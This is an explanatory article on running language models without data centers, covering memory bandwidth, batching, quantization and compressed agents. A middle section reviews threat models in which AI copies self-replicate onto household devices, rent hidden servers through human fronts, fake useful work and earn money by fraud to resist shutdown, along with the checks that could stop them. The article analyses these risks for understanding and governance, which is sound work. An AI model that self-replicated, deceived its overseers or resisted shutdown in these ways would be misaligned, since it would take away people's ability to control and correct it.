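# Running AI on Phones, Home Computers and Other Dispersed Hardware Without Data Centers

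## What running a language model demands of a machine

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most people use one through an app that sends their question over the internet to a data center, a building full of specialized chips, and returns the answer. But many developers release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run on their own hardware, and people now run them on gaming computers, phones and even television boxes. Whether capable AI could keep working this way if the data centers closed is partly a political question and partly an engineering one, and the first engineering issue to consider is memory.

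### Parameters, tokens, training and inference

A downloaded model is mostly a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Small models have about a billion of them, and the largest have more than a trillion. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the hardware and economics of AI, was for xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5×10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A desktop processor doing a trillion operations a second would need about 16 million years to do that many.

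Inference means running a finished model, whose parameters no longer change, to get output. The computation required grows with the number of tokens, the units of text a model reads or writes. A token is about three quarters of an English word. Inference has two phases. The machine first reads the prompt, and it can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel. Then it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Every new token takes another pass through the model, so a 500-word answer takes nearly 700 passes.

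### Memory, bandwidth, arithmetic, electricity

The machine has to hold the model's weights in memory. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits and loses some accuracy, reduces that to 13.5 GB at 4 bits. Real files are larger than this calculation gives. The 4-bit, one-billion-parameter model that Saxton (2026) put on a cheap home computer in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* was a 768 MB file, compared with a calculated 500 MB. If a model does not fit in memory, the machine has to fetch part of it from storage for every token, which is far slower. This happened in *LazyWeights* (2026), where storage speed rather than memory speed limited how fast a seven-billion-parameter model ran on a small Nvidia board.

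A machine has to hold the model's weights in memory, and its chip has to read them. The speed of reading is limited by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the chip can read from its memory. The chip also does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. It uses electricity throughout, even while waiting for data.

These limits bind very unequally. Suppose a model has *N* parameters of *p* bytes each, on a chip that reads *B* bytes and performs *C* operations per second. One reading of the weights takes *pN/B* seconds, and the arithmetic for one token takes 2*N/C* seconds. The chip can do both at the same time, so, as Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, sets out, the slower of the two decides:

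time per token = max( *pN/B* , 2*N/C* )

For a single conversation, reading the model from memory nearly always takes longer than the arithmetic. By the figures in *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), a modern desktop or server processor does about a trillion operations a second but reads only about 50 GB a second, so it could do 20 operations on each byte it reads. A 4-bit model needs only four, so the processor sits idle about four fifths of the time. The gap between arithmetic and memory speed is wider on data-center chips. For a seven-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's A100, *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives a memory-bandwidth limit of about 145 tokens a second for one user and an arithmetic limit on the order of 10,000.

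Drop the arithmetic and turn the first term upside down, and the result is a rule of thumb for any device:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

At 4 bits, the 27-billion-parameter model requires the chip to read 13.5 GB for each token. A top gaming graphics card reads about 1,800 GB a second, which limits it to about 130 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads. The desktop processor, which reads 50 GB a second, is limited to fewer than four tokens a second.

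### How well the rule holds

Memory bandwidth sets an upper bound on speed, and a cheap card can come closer to its bound than an expensive one. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models of seven to eight billion parameters on four Nvidia cards, each serving one user. On one of the models, the L4, a modest card with 300 GB/s of bandwidth, ran at about 81% of the speed its bandwidth allows. The H100, the standard data-center chip of recent years, with 3,350 GB/s, ran at 27%. Chen traced much of the gap to a fixed overhead. For every token, the computer has to launch a long series of small operations on the card, and this takes up a larger share of the time on a fast card. When Chen recorded the series once and replayed it as a block, the H100 sped up by 26% and the L4 by 3%.

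With the best setting Chen found for each card, the L4 took 17.4 milliseconds per token and the H100 took 11.8, although the H100 has eleven times the bandwidth. The difference is this small partly because the L4 ran a 4-bit copy of the model while the H100 ran a 16-bit one, and partly because of software. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, got 140 tokens a second from an H100 with an eight-billion-parameter model, about two thirds of the maximum the rule gives at 16 bits. Still, for one person having one conversation with a small model, the H100's advantage is smaller than the specifications suggest.

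Speculative decoding can get around the rule. A small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so one reading of the large model's weights can yield more than one token. Erdil calculates that this can roughly halve the time per token if the large model accepts about 80% of the drafts. Speculative decoding can also slow generation down. Verma tested a cruder method, which drafts by copying earlier stretches of the text, and measured less than half the normal speed for a single user.

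Model design makes a larger difference. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The parameters it uses for a given token are its active parameters. A model with 30 billion parameters, three billion of them active, still needs about 15 GB of memory at 4 bits, because the next token may use any expert. But it reads only about 1.5 GB per token, so the ceiling on that 50 GB/s desktop processor rises from about three tokens a second to about 33. The rule therefore counts only the bytes of the active weights. Mixture-of-experts models suit machines with plenty of slow memory, which many home computers have.

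### Batching

When the chip serves only one user, it leaves most of its arithmetic capacity unused. A data center uses that capacity to process other people's requests. The chip reads a block of weights once, applies it to the next token of every waiting conversation, and moves on to the next block. This technique, called batching, is the main reason a token from a data center costs so little.

In the formula above, only the arithmetic grows with the number of users; the reading time stays the same. Users are therefore nearly free to add until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, which with Erdil's figures for the H100 and 16-bit weights happens at around 300 simultaneous conversations. Verma measured the effect on one H100 with an eight-billion-parameter model, assuming a rental price of $4 an hour:

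| Requests handled together | Tokens per second, all users | Chip cost per million tokens | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | $7.96 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 947 | $1.17 | 1.9 |
| 32 | 3,377 | $0.33 | 2.1 |
| 128 | 10,230 | $0.11 | 2.8 |
| Continuous (new requests join as others finish) | 17,686 | $0.06 | 6.5 |

At 128 requests, each user gets about 80 tokens a second instead of 140, but the chip produces 73 times as many tokens in total. Each token also takes less energy, because a busy chip draws only somewhat more power than a waiting one. In a separate test, Verma found that energy per token fell from 4.70 joules with one request to 0.10 with 64. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller saving, a factor of three to five, across a large set of models, probably because its comparisons start from servers that already carry several users. Verma's test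 is more relevant for comparing a single-user home computer with a busy data center, because it starts from one request.

Long conversations limit this gain. For each conversation, the chip keeps a working record of the text so far, called the key-value cache, which users cannot share. On an H100 running a 14-billion-parameter model, Verma found room for about 245,000 tokens of cache, enough for 119 conversations of 2,048 tokens or seven of 32,768. The chip also has to read a conversation's cache to generate each new token. Erdil calculates that with Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, each user with 100,000 tokens of context adds 36 GB of reading per token. From about the seventh user, the chip reads more data from the caches than from the model's weights.

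Grouping requests also saves little energy when the prompts are long and the answers short. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, found that for ten-token answers, grouping 16 requests cut the energy per token by a factor of 6.3 with prompts of about 500 tokens, but by a factor of only 1.17 with prompts of about 4,000. Reading a long prompt already keeps the arithmetic units busy, which leaves little idle capacity for other users' requests. AI agents tend to benefit less from grouping because they work through long tasks and carry a long record with them.

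Batching does not require a data center. Someone who runs thirty agents at once on a gaming card gets part of the same benefit, within the limits of the card's memory. But a household doesn't have a few hundred users sending requests at all hours to keep the batches full.

### What a data center adds

A data center has demand from many users at once and fast connections between its chips, and a home has neither. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so operators split them across several, which must exchange intermediate results many times for every token. In Erdil's model, an efficient arrangement for DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight mixture-of-experts model, uses 54 H100s with 247 conversations in progress. By Erdil's figures, H100s read from each other at 450 GB a second inside one server and 50 GB a second between servers. Home internet connections can carry only a tiny fraction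 as much data, with much longer delays.

A data center also supplies cooling, steady power with backup, and staff who replace what breaks, because chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each justify their price only if they run day and night. Chung and colleagues put the AI chips' share of a data center's power at 50 to 70%; cooling, networks and ordinary processors use most of the rest.

The usual unit for comparing such sites is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses it to express the total capacity of a mix of chips as a number of H100s. Epoch AI credits one site, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs. The unit is weak here because it counts only arithmetic. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*,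 proposes an index that also includes memory and the links between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Including memory and links should also lower the rating of dispersed hardware. A thousand phones may match the arithmetic of several H100s and still be unable to do the work of one, because no single phone holds the model and the links between phones are slow.

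If a data center loses its grid connection or cooling, or a court orders it to close, everything running there stops. Critics of centralized AI, and some people who want a way to stop it, call the data center a single point of failure, meaning one component whose loss stops the whole system. This is only loosely true of AI as a whole, because an operator that loses one site can load the same weights at another. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's count of more than 60 very large sites in operation or under construction in July 2026. Together they have about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing, so most of the capacity is elsewhere.

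Ownership of AI computing is more concentrated than its location. According to Epoch AI's *hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. A government that wanted to switch off most large-scale AI would need to contact only a few companies. Their biggest buildings use as much power as a city and are hard to hide.

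### Four kinds of dispersed hardware

Phones are the most numerous alternative to data centers. They have little memory, which the model must share with everything else on the phone, and they run on a battery. Personal computers vary widely in memory bandwidth, from laptops with 50 GB a second, as in the example above, to gaming machines with more than thirty times that.

Cheap connected devices include television boxes, smart appliances and the single-board computers that hobbyists use for home automation. Anthropic's researchers linked 15 television boxes, at about $55 each, and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across them. Saxton reports a speed of 0.39 tokens a second, or one word every three to four seconds. Such devices matter more for their number and weak security than for their power. In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026)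 reports the company's warning that models might spread across smart TVs and ovens without human help.

A small private cluster is a handful of good graphics cards or high-memory computers that one person or group owns, perhaps with solar panels and batteries. These clusters come closest to a data center, since the machines sit side by side and can use fast cables instead of the internet. The boundary is not sharp, because a server with eight H100s has the same internal links in a garage as in a data center.

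## Three views of AI without data centers

Open-weight models are already stored on phones, home computers and private clusters, and closing every data center would not delete them. Some argue that no one could switch off AI spread over millions of ordinary machines. Others reply that the AI people would most want to switch off is too large to run on them. One can also argue that dispersal only changes what AI depends on, from data centers to household electricity, internet providers, device makers and chip factories.

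Most of the debate is about AI that runs without anyone's permission, because an off switch matters most then. Much of the debate applies equally to people who run an assistant on their own computer and don't want anyone to be able to take it away.

### The case that dispersal removes the off switch

Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, give the latest version of this argument. The two Anthropic researchers write about self-replication, in which an AI agent installs a working copy of a model and its software on another machine without human help. Worms, programs that spread from computer to computer on their own, are decades old, but an ordinary worm can only follow the instructions its author wrote. Zhou and Freeman have in mind a worm that brings a language model along and runs it on the machines it reaches, so that it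 can work out how to use a device its author never planned for. With the steps spelled out, the argument is:

1. A trained model is a file. Copying it costs almost nothing, and the copy works as well as the original.
2. Models small enough for cheap devices will soon be able to install themselves on unfamiliar hardware and go on from there to the next machine.
3. Such devices are numerous and often insecure, and they belong to millions of different people, so no company or government can turn them all off.
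4. Any copies that survive a shutdown can make new ones.
5. So once such a model is loose, closing the data centers does not stop it.

Hardly anyone disputes that models are easy to copy, but the claim about what small models will soon do is a forecast. Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters can already carry out many of the separate steps but make mistakes when combining them, and that only larger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. They expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate. Their argument therefore depends on a short capability lag, the time between a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) reaching some level and a model on cheaper hardware matching it.

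Others have put the conclusion more strongly. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, says in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that a rogue AI with copies on thousands of computers could soon be impossible to shut down. A month before Zhou and Freeman's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within a year AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with "a persistent botnet", according to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). A botnet is a network of devices controlled without their owners' consent.

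The lack of an off switch does not by itself make the copies permanent. Owners, device makers and internet providers would be cleaning up machines while the worm spread, and the outcome would depend on who was faster. If the number of copies grows by a fraction *g* each day and defenders then remove a fraction *r* of them, the population shrinks whenever

(1 + *g*)(1 − *r*) < 1

Zhou and Freeman expect slow growth, with a doubling time of days. If it is three days, the number of copies grows by 26% a day, and defenders who remove more than about 21% of them daily will eventually get rid of them all. Without any removal, the worm would take two months to spread from one device to a million, which leaves some time to respond. But removing a fifth of all copies every day is hard when nobody knows where they are, and if a cleanup stops early, the remaining copies can spread again. The claim that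 the worm would be hard to shut down is therefore easier to defend than the claim that it would be impossible.

### Karnofsky's hidden headquarters

An older form of the argument, which has little to do with household devices, appears in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post by Holden Karnofsky on his blog, Cold Takes. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, asks the reader to suppose that AI systems with roughly human abilities exist in huge numbers and coordinate against people. He considers the objection that people could just unplug the servers, and grants that this would make things harder for the AIs, but does not find it very comforting.

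He reasons that if most of the servers were in a few places, people could attack or close those places and drastically cut the number of AIs. The AIs would therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers and factories without interference. He suggests they might use payment, persuasion or threats to get people to rent servers for them, and the authorities might not notice because the property would officially belong to a human. They might also stay on a company's own servers and fake signs of useful work. If they already operated military equipment, they might defend some territory or make a deal with a government.

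Karnofsky thinks such a base could fit a big population of AIs in a small space, perhaps underground, or split them among many sites. The AIs could earn money and buy more hardware. In time, attacking them might become dangerous enough that governments would hesitate, as they do with many fairly small countries. He also thinks a world in which people are cautious and build few AIs could be worse in one respect, because a single AI that copied itself would have little competition for server space.

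Karnofsky calls all this speculative and offers it as a set of examples. He argues that nobody should count on one particular way of stopping such a population. METR, a research organization that tests how well AI models can act on their own, worked out a more economic version in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). In this version, a model gets out of its developer's control through theft, a leak or open release. Its copies earn money, for example through online fraud, spend it on computing power, and spread across hidden clusters that the authorities would struggle to find. METR found no decisive barrier to such a population growing large.

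These two accounts disperse AI differently from Zhou and Freeman's. Their AIs run on proper servers and are protected because nobody knows who is really using the hardware. Using servers avoids the objection that a television box is too weak to run anything impressive, but the AIs still need data-center chips, which are much easier for a government to track than televisions.

### The case that dispersal gives up the ability that matters

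Governments can use those chips to control AI, according to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They begin, like Zhou and Freeman, from the fact that models are easy to copy. Data and algorithms are too, so laws that try to restrict any of these have little to hold on to. Hardware is a physical thing, and the paper lists four properties that make it easier to govern:

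- It is detectable, because large-scale AI work often takes thousands of chips in a large building that uses a lot of power.
- It is excludable, meaning that a seller or a government can keep a chip from someone, which is much harder with a file.
- It is quantifiable, because people can measure, report and check computing power.
- It comes from a concentrated supply chain, in which a handful of companies dominate several of the steps.

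Sastry and colleagues wrote about how to govern AI generally, and they did not ask what would happen if the data centers closed. But their premises lead to an answer when combined with the limits of small devices:

1. The abilities that would make an unstoppable AI dangerous, or a private one especially valuable, are found in the largest models.
2. Training those models, and running them at scale, takes thousands of specialized chips in buildings that governments can find.
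3. Household devices cannot take over this work, because each has little memory and the connections between them are slow.
4. So closing the data centers removes the most important abilities, and the models that survive elsewhere are too weak to matter much.

Nolan reports that some frontier models may have more than five trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, that many parameters would take up about 2.5 TB, enough to fill the memory of more than 600 of the 4 GB television boxes in Anthropic's experiment. Security experts say in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that large models are too big and need too many resources to spread the way a worm does.

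The argument is stronger for training than for running a single copy. The same 2.5 TB would fit in the memory of about four servers with eight H100s each, leaving almost no room for the key-value cache. Four servers don't need a huge building, and a front company could rent them. Someone with a stolen frontier model could therefore run it secretly, though only for a limited number of simultaneous conversations. To serve millions of people, or to train a more capable successor, they would need a site that uses enough electricity to stand out in a utility's records.

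Training matters because copying a model does not improve it. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) draws this distinction. A worm with a million copies of a small model could still be unable to do a task that the model is bad at. The forecast that small models will soon catch up also assumes that the data centers stay open, because developers train small models there too, often on text that larger models have written. If the data centers closed, small models would probably improve much more slowly, and the capability lag could stop shrinking.

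Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic progress, better hardware and specialized models with dangerous abilities among the limits of their approach, and they say that governments will probably need other tools for risky small-scale uses. Still, they advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. A policy that followed this advice would leave home computers unmonitored, which is reasonable only as long as those computers can't do much harm.

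The best-known critics of the Anthropic post make a narrower complaint, about the evidence that small models are close to replicating. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not show what the headline claimed. The Dispute Index reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology news site The Register. These objections do not imply that small models will never replicate.

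The experiment does support, in one respect, the view that dispersal makes AI less capable. The model that directed the copying ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it. The test therefore showed a capable model spreading software to weak machines while it stayed on a stronger one. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this limit, and because of it their warning depends on the forecast about small models.

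### The case that dispersal exchanges one dependence for several

The argument in this part is a reconstruction. Its pieces come from people who were arguing for other things, including Karnofsky, whose imagined headquarters has factories as well as servers. Put together, they make a case that neither of the other views answers:

1. A model runs only while its hardware has power, and most household devices get theirs from the public grid.
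2. Devices that share work, or that spread copies of a model, need a network, which on any large scale means internet providers.
3. Device makers keep some control over the phones, televisions and computers they have sold, through software updates and user accounts.
4. Hardware wears out, and new chips come from a supply chain that a few companies dominate.
5. People operate all of these systems and can withdraw them.
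6. So AI without data centers is still dependent on people, and will be until it can run and repair the whole chain itself.

The supply chain is the best-documented part. Sastry and colleagues describe it as highly complex and slow to respond to changes in demand. Few companies design advanced chips, few manufacture them, and few supply the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. These companies rely on other suppliers, electricity, water and skilled workers. An AI headquarters with a few thousand chips would not come close to replacing this supply chain.

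Karnofsky would answer that the dependence is temporary. In his scenario, the AIs first buy what they need through human allies and later build their own factories. This seems possible in principle, but until then the AIs have to trade with the economy they are hiding from. Whether that trade gives anyone control over them depends on whether sellers know who their customers are, since a chip company that doesn't check has no more power over an AI headquarters than over any other buyer.

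Dispersed hardware also stops much sooner without power than without new chips. A desktop computer stops the moment the power fails, and a phone lasts perhaps a day, but a chip can run for years after the factory that made it has closed. Controlling the factories is therefore a way to stop AI from growing, but it works too slowly to end an emergency. A small cluster with solar panels and batteries can run without the grid, but it can't replace its own broken parts.

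The main weakness of this argument is that a switch can exist but do too much harm to be used. When a government closes a data center, it mainly hurts the operator and its customers, but cutting a city's power to stop a worm also shuts off refrigerators, water pumps and, once their generators run out of fuel, hospitals. Internet providers face a similar choice if the infected machines are in millions of customers' homes. Remote control by device makers looks more usable, because a maker could in principle disable one program and leave the rest of the device working.

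Ordinary botnets are a useful comparison because they also depend on the grid, internet providers and other people's hardware. Reuters notes that they have been around since the early days of the internet, so their dependence on the human economy has not been enough to get rid of them. It has probably limited what they can become, since a botnet that seriously damaged the networks it ran on would also damage itself.

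### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about how capable a model can fit on one device. If a phone or a television box can hold a model that can plan and carry out long tasks, closing the data centers would remove less AI capability than the compute-governance argument implies. Otherwise, the question is whether many weak devices can share a larger model over home internet connections and run it fast enough to be useful.

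Energy is another limit. A home computer that uses far more electricity per answer than a data center could still serve its owner well, but millions of them could not cheaply replace the data centers' total output. The more power the hardware needs, the more solar panels and batteries a group that wants to be independent of the grid has to buy.

Running AI on hijacked devices depends on how many devices someone can gather and how long they can keep them. By the inequality above, a worm that spreads quickly can still die out if owners and companies clean up devices faster than it infects them. Much of that cleanup would depend on who can switch devices off, or at least stop a particular program from running on them, without the owner's help. If a few device makers can do this on most of the machines involved, they have much of the control over the AI, even though the hardware is dispersed.

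Another question is whether the AI that remains would be dangerous. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says in its Frontier AI Trends Report that the harm from self-replicating AI could range from a minor annoyance to costly cyberattacks, and could be hard to reverse. A small model with a million copies might be able to send scam messages all day but still be far too weak for the weapons research that Karnofsky worries about. The same gap in ability determines whether an assistant would still be worth having for people who want to keep one at home.

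## What a single phone, computer or TV box can run

In August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. At its original 16 bits per weight it needs 56 GB of memory, more than any gaming card has. The guide *Qwen3.8* from Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, lists copies that need 31 GB at 8 bits, 16 to 19 GB at 4 bits and 9 to 11 GB at 2 bits. A 2-bit copy would fit on an ordinary laptop, but it may no longer be able to do the tasks that made the original useful.

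### How quantization works

A conversion program splits the weights into small groups, often of 32 or 128. In each group it finds the largest weight, ignoring the sign, and chooses a step size Δ that gives this weight the largest available integer, *Q*. In the simplest scheme *Q* is 7 at 4 bits and 3 at 3 bits. Every weight *w* in the group then becomes an integer *q*:

Δ = max|*w*| / *Q*,  *q* = round(*w* / Δ)

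For each group of weights, the file stores the integers and one scale, Δ. To run the model, the chip multiplies each integer by its group's scale, which gives a number close to the original weight.

Suppose the largest weight in a group of four is 0.70. The step is 0.10 at 4 bits and about 0.23 at 3 bits.

| Original weight | 4-bit integer | Value recovered | 3-bit integer | Value recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
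| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 3 | 0.70 |
| −0.47 | −5 | −0.50 | −2 | −0.47 |
| 0.11 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 3 bits instead of 4, the third weight rounds to zero. One unusually large weight can cause the same problem at 4 bits. If the first weight were 2.10, the step would be 0.30, and both small weights would round to zero. *Why Sub-4-Bit Vision CNNs Collapse and Where Mixed-Precision Recovery Stops* (2026) describes this problem in small image-recognition networks. Large language models tolerate it better because each of their sums includes thousands of weights, so many of the rounding errors cancel.

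Small groups limit how many weights lose precision because of one outlier, but they require storing more scales. A 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which increases the size of a 4-bit copy of a 27-billion-parameter model from 13.5 GB to 15.2 GB.

Better methods do more than round each weight to the nearest step. GPTQ, a common one, adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to offset its earlier rounding errors. The choice of method can matter as much as the number of bits. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tested a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on six sets of reasoning problems. At 4 bits, plain rounding cut the model's average score from 72.5% to 61.2%, while GPTQ cut it only to 71.6%.

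### What fewer bits cost

The loss is usually too small to notice at 8 bits and small on most tests at 4 bits. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports typical losses of 1 to 4% at both settings, but some are much larger, including a 17% loss at 8 bits for one older model on one test. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) rates 4-bit weights as nearly lossless and 3-bit weights as risky for models that reason at length before answering.

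Small models lose more accuracy than large ones at 3 bits. In Lian and colleagues' tests, the four-billion-parameter model lost 5 to 27 points on reasoning problems, depending on the method, but only 1 to 3 points on general-knowledge and common-sense questions. A 30-billion-parameter model lost 0 to 10 points on reasoning. Most of these tests had 100 questions, so chance could explain a difference of a few points but not one of 27.

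In the same experiments, quantized models often wrote more before answering, which offset some of the speed they gained from being smaller. At 3 bits, the small model's reasoning was 25 to 292% longer on average, and the larger model's was 19 to 60% longer. Even at 4 bits, the small model took 292 seconds to finish one set of problems that the 16-bit original finished in 285.

Agents are a harder test, because one mistake can spoil the steps that follow. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran models as customer-service agents that look up records and change settings by calling software tools. Google's Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model with 31 billion parameters, solved 65.4% of the telecom tasks at 4 bits, against 66.7% at 16 bits. But the share of its calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% at 16 bits to 38.3% at 4 bits. The final score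 barely moved because the test allows ten failed calls per task and the agent usually recovered. Counting only the tasks solved with at most two failed calls widened the gap from 1.3 points to 16.7.

Qwen3.6-27B, the predecessor of Qwen3.8-27B, almost never made this mistake at 16 bits and made it hardly more often at 4 bits. Jang and colleagues conclude that quantization mostly multiplies errors a model already makes. A 4-bit agent is therefore a reasonable choice for a home user if the original model was reliable and the software lets the agent retry, but less so where a single wrong action does harm.

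Dong and colleagues found that quantizing models to 4 bits reduced performance by 1 to 3% on tool use but by 10 to 15% on realistic applications, according to the summary of their work in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026).

*NariQ* (Kim, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well models compressed below 4 bits handle long tasks. Kim used DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming jobs that take an agent an average of about 150 tool calls each. Existing 3-bit copies of Qwen3.8-27B did well on short problems. One scored 96.9% on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, compared with 97.7% for the original, but it solved only 63% as many DeepSWE jobs as the original. Kim attributes the drop to how developers tune such copies, often using short passages of web text. Kim's method tunes the copy on the original model's own work as an agent and gives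 more bits to the parts where errors matter most.

| Bits per weight | File size (GB) | DeepSWE jobs solved (of 113) | AIME score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 55.6 | 44 | 97.7 |
| 3.0 | 10.1 | 47 | 98.3 |
| 2.5 | 8.4 | 46 | 96.5 |
| 2.0 | 6.8 | 33 | 86.0 |

The compressed copies' small lead over the original on DeepSWE is noise, since each job got only one attempt. Kim also tested only one model. Still, if a model keeps its ability as an agent at 8.4 GB, far more machines can run it.

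Other papers also find a collapse at about 2 bits. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) reports that a seven-billion-parameter model used tools in Polish about equally well from 8 bits down to 3 but failed at 2. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that 2-bit models get stuck in loops and run out of room before they answer, and that the effect is mild in a 32-billion-parameter model but strong in an eight-billion-parameter one.

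### Training with few bits

More training can recover part of the loss. In *quantization-aware training*, the developer rounds the weights during training, so that the model learns to work with the rounded values. *Right On Q* (2026) describes a version in which the 2-bit model is trained on text it generated. A four-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 47% on a programming test, compared with 28% with an earlier training method, and its wrong answers were shorter.

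Developers can also train models to use few bits per weight from the start. Each weight in Microsoft's BitNet models is −1, 0 or +1, which takes about 1.58 bits. The best-known BitNet model, from 2025, has two billion parameters, so it is weak evidence of how well the approach would work at 27 billion.

PrismML converted the finished Qwen3.8-27B model to the same three values. In *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, Bartlett (2026) found that the 7.2 GB file ran 1.8 times as fast as a 4-bit copy on an older gaming card, but got 12 items right instead of 19 on a 47-item sorting test. This is one hobbyist's test, but it is consistent with Kim's result at 2.0 bits.

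### Why small models keep improving

Compression only preserves what a model can already do. Much of the improvement in home AI comes from developers making models more capable without adding parameters.

One way is distillation, which means training a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In the classic form, the student learns to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the one token that came next in the training text. A simpler form trains the student on answers the teacher has written. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this simpler form in January 2025, when it trained an existing Qwen model on the output of its much larger reasoning model, R1. In Epoch AI's data, the resulting 32-billion-parameter model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared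 with 47% for the Qwen model of the same size from four months earlier.

Developers also train small models on far more text than they used to. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study worked out how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between parameters and data. A developer who expects a model to run on home computers has reason to use more data than Chinchilla recommends, because extra training doesn't make the file larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that data per active parameter has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent open models have used about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio of data to parameters.

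Small models can also reason in writing before they answer, which makes them more accurate but slower. On a slow device, the added accuracy isn't worth the wait. The four-billion-parameter model in Lian and colleagues' tests wrote about 21,000 tokens per AIME problem, which would take about 35 minutes at ten tokens a second.

### Memory for long tasks

The key-value cache, the model's record of the text so far, also takes up memory, and an agent fills it quickly. Its size follows from the layer counts on Qwen's page for the model. Only 16 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers keep a full record, and the other 48 keep a summary of fixed size. For each token, each of the 16 layers stores two sets of four vectors, with 256 numbers per vector and, at 16 bits, two bytes per number:

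16 × 2 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes per token

According to Kim, an agent on a DeepSWE job typically has 92,000 tokens in context, which would take 6 GB of memory. The model's limit of 262,144 tokens would take 17 GB, more than the calculated size of the 4-bit weights. If all 64 layers kept a full record, these figures would be four times as large, and a 92,000-token task would fill a 24 GB card, leaving no room for the weights.

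A 24 GB card can therefore hold the 4-bit model and a moderately long task, with little to spare. Popular AI's *Qwen3.8-27B requirements* (2026) similarly describes 24 GB as workable and 32 GB as comfortable. With Kim's 2.5-bit file, the weights and a 92,000-token cache take about 14.4 GB, which in principle fits on a 16 GB card.

Long contexts also slow the model down. On a workstation card, Kim's 2.5-bit copy generated 99 tokens a second with about 4,000 tokens in context and 77 with about 64,000.

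### What fits on which device

The table below applies the bandwidth rule to typical hardware, using manufacturers' figures for memory bandwidth. Each row gives a model that fits in memory with some room left for the operating system and the task, though not always the largest such model. The speed limits assume a short conversation.

| Device | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Model and size of its weights | Limit by the rule (tokens/s) | Measured (tokens/s) |
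|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV box, 4 GB | about 10 | Gemma 4 E2B, 1.5 GB | 7 | – |
| Phone, 12 GB | about 75 | 8 billion parameters at 4 bits, 4.5 GB | 17 | – |
| Laptop, 16 GB | 50 to 120 | Qwen3.8-27B at 2.5 bits, 8.4 GB | 6 to 14 | – |
| Gaming card, 24 GB | about 1,000 | Gemma 4 31B at 4 bits, 20 GB | 50 | over 30 |
| Gaming card, 32 GB | about 1,800 | Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits, 17 GB | 106 | 89 with a 3-bit copy, whose limit is 178 |
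| Desktop, 128 GB shared | about 270 | Qwen3-235B-A22B at 3 bits, 88 GB | 33 | – |
| Desktop, 512 GB shared | about 820 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B at 4 bits, 199 GB | 96 | – |

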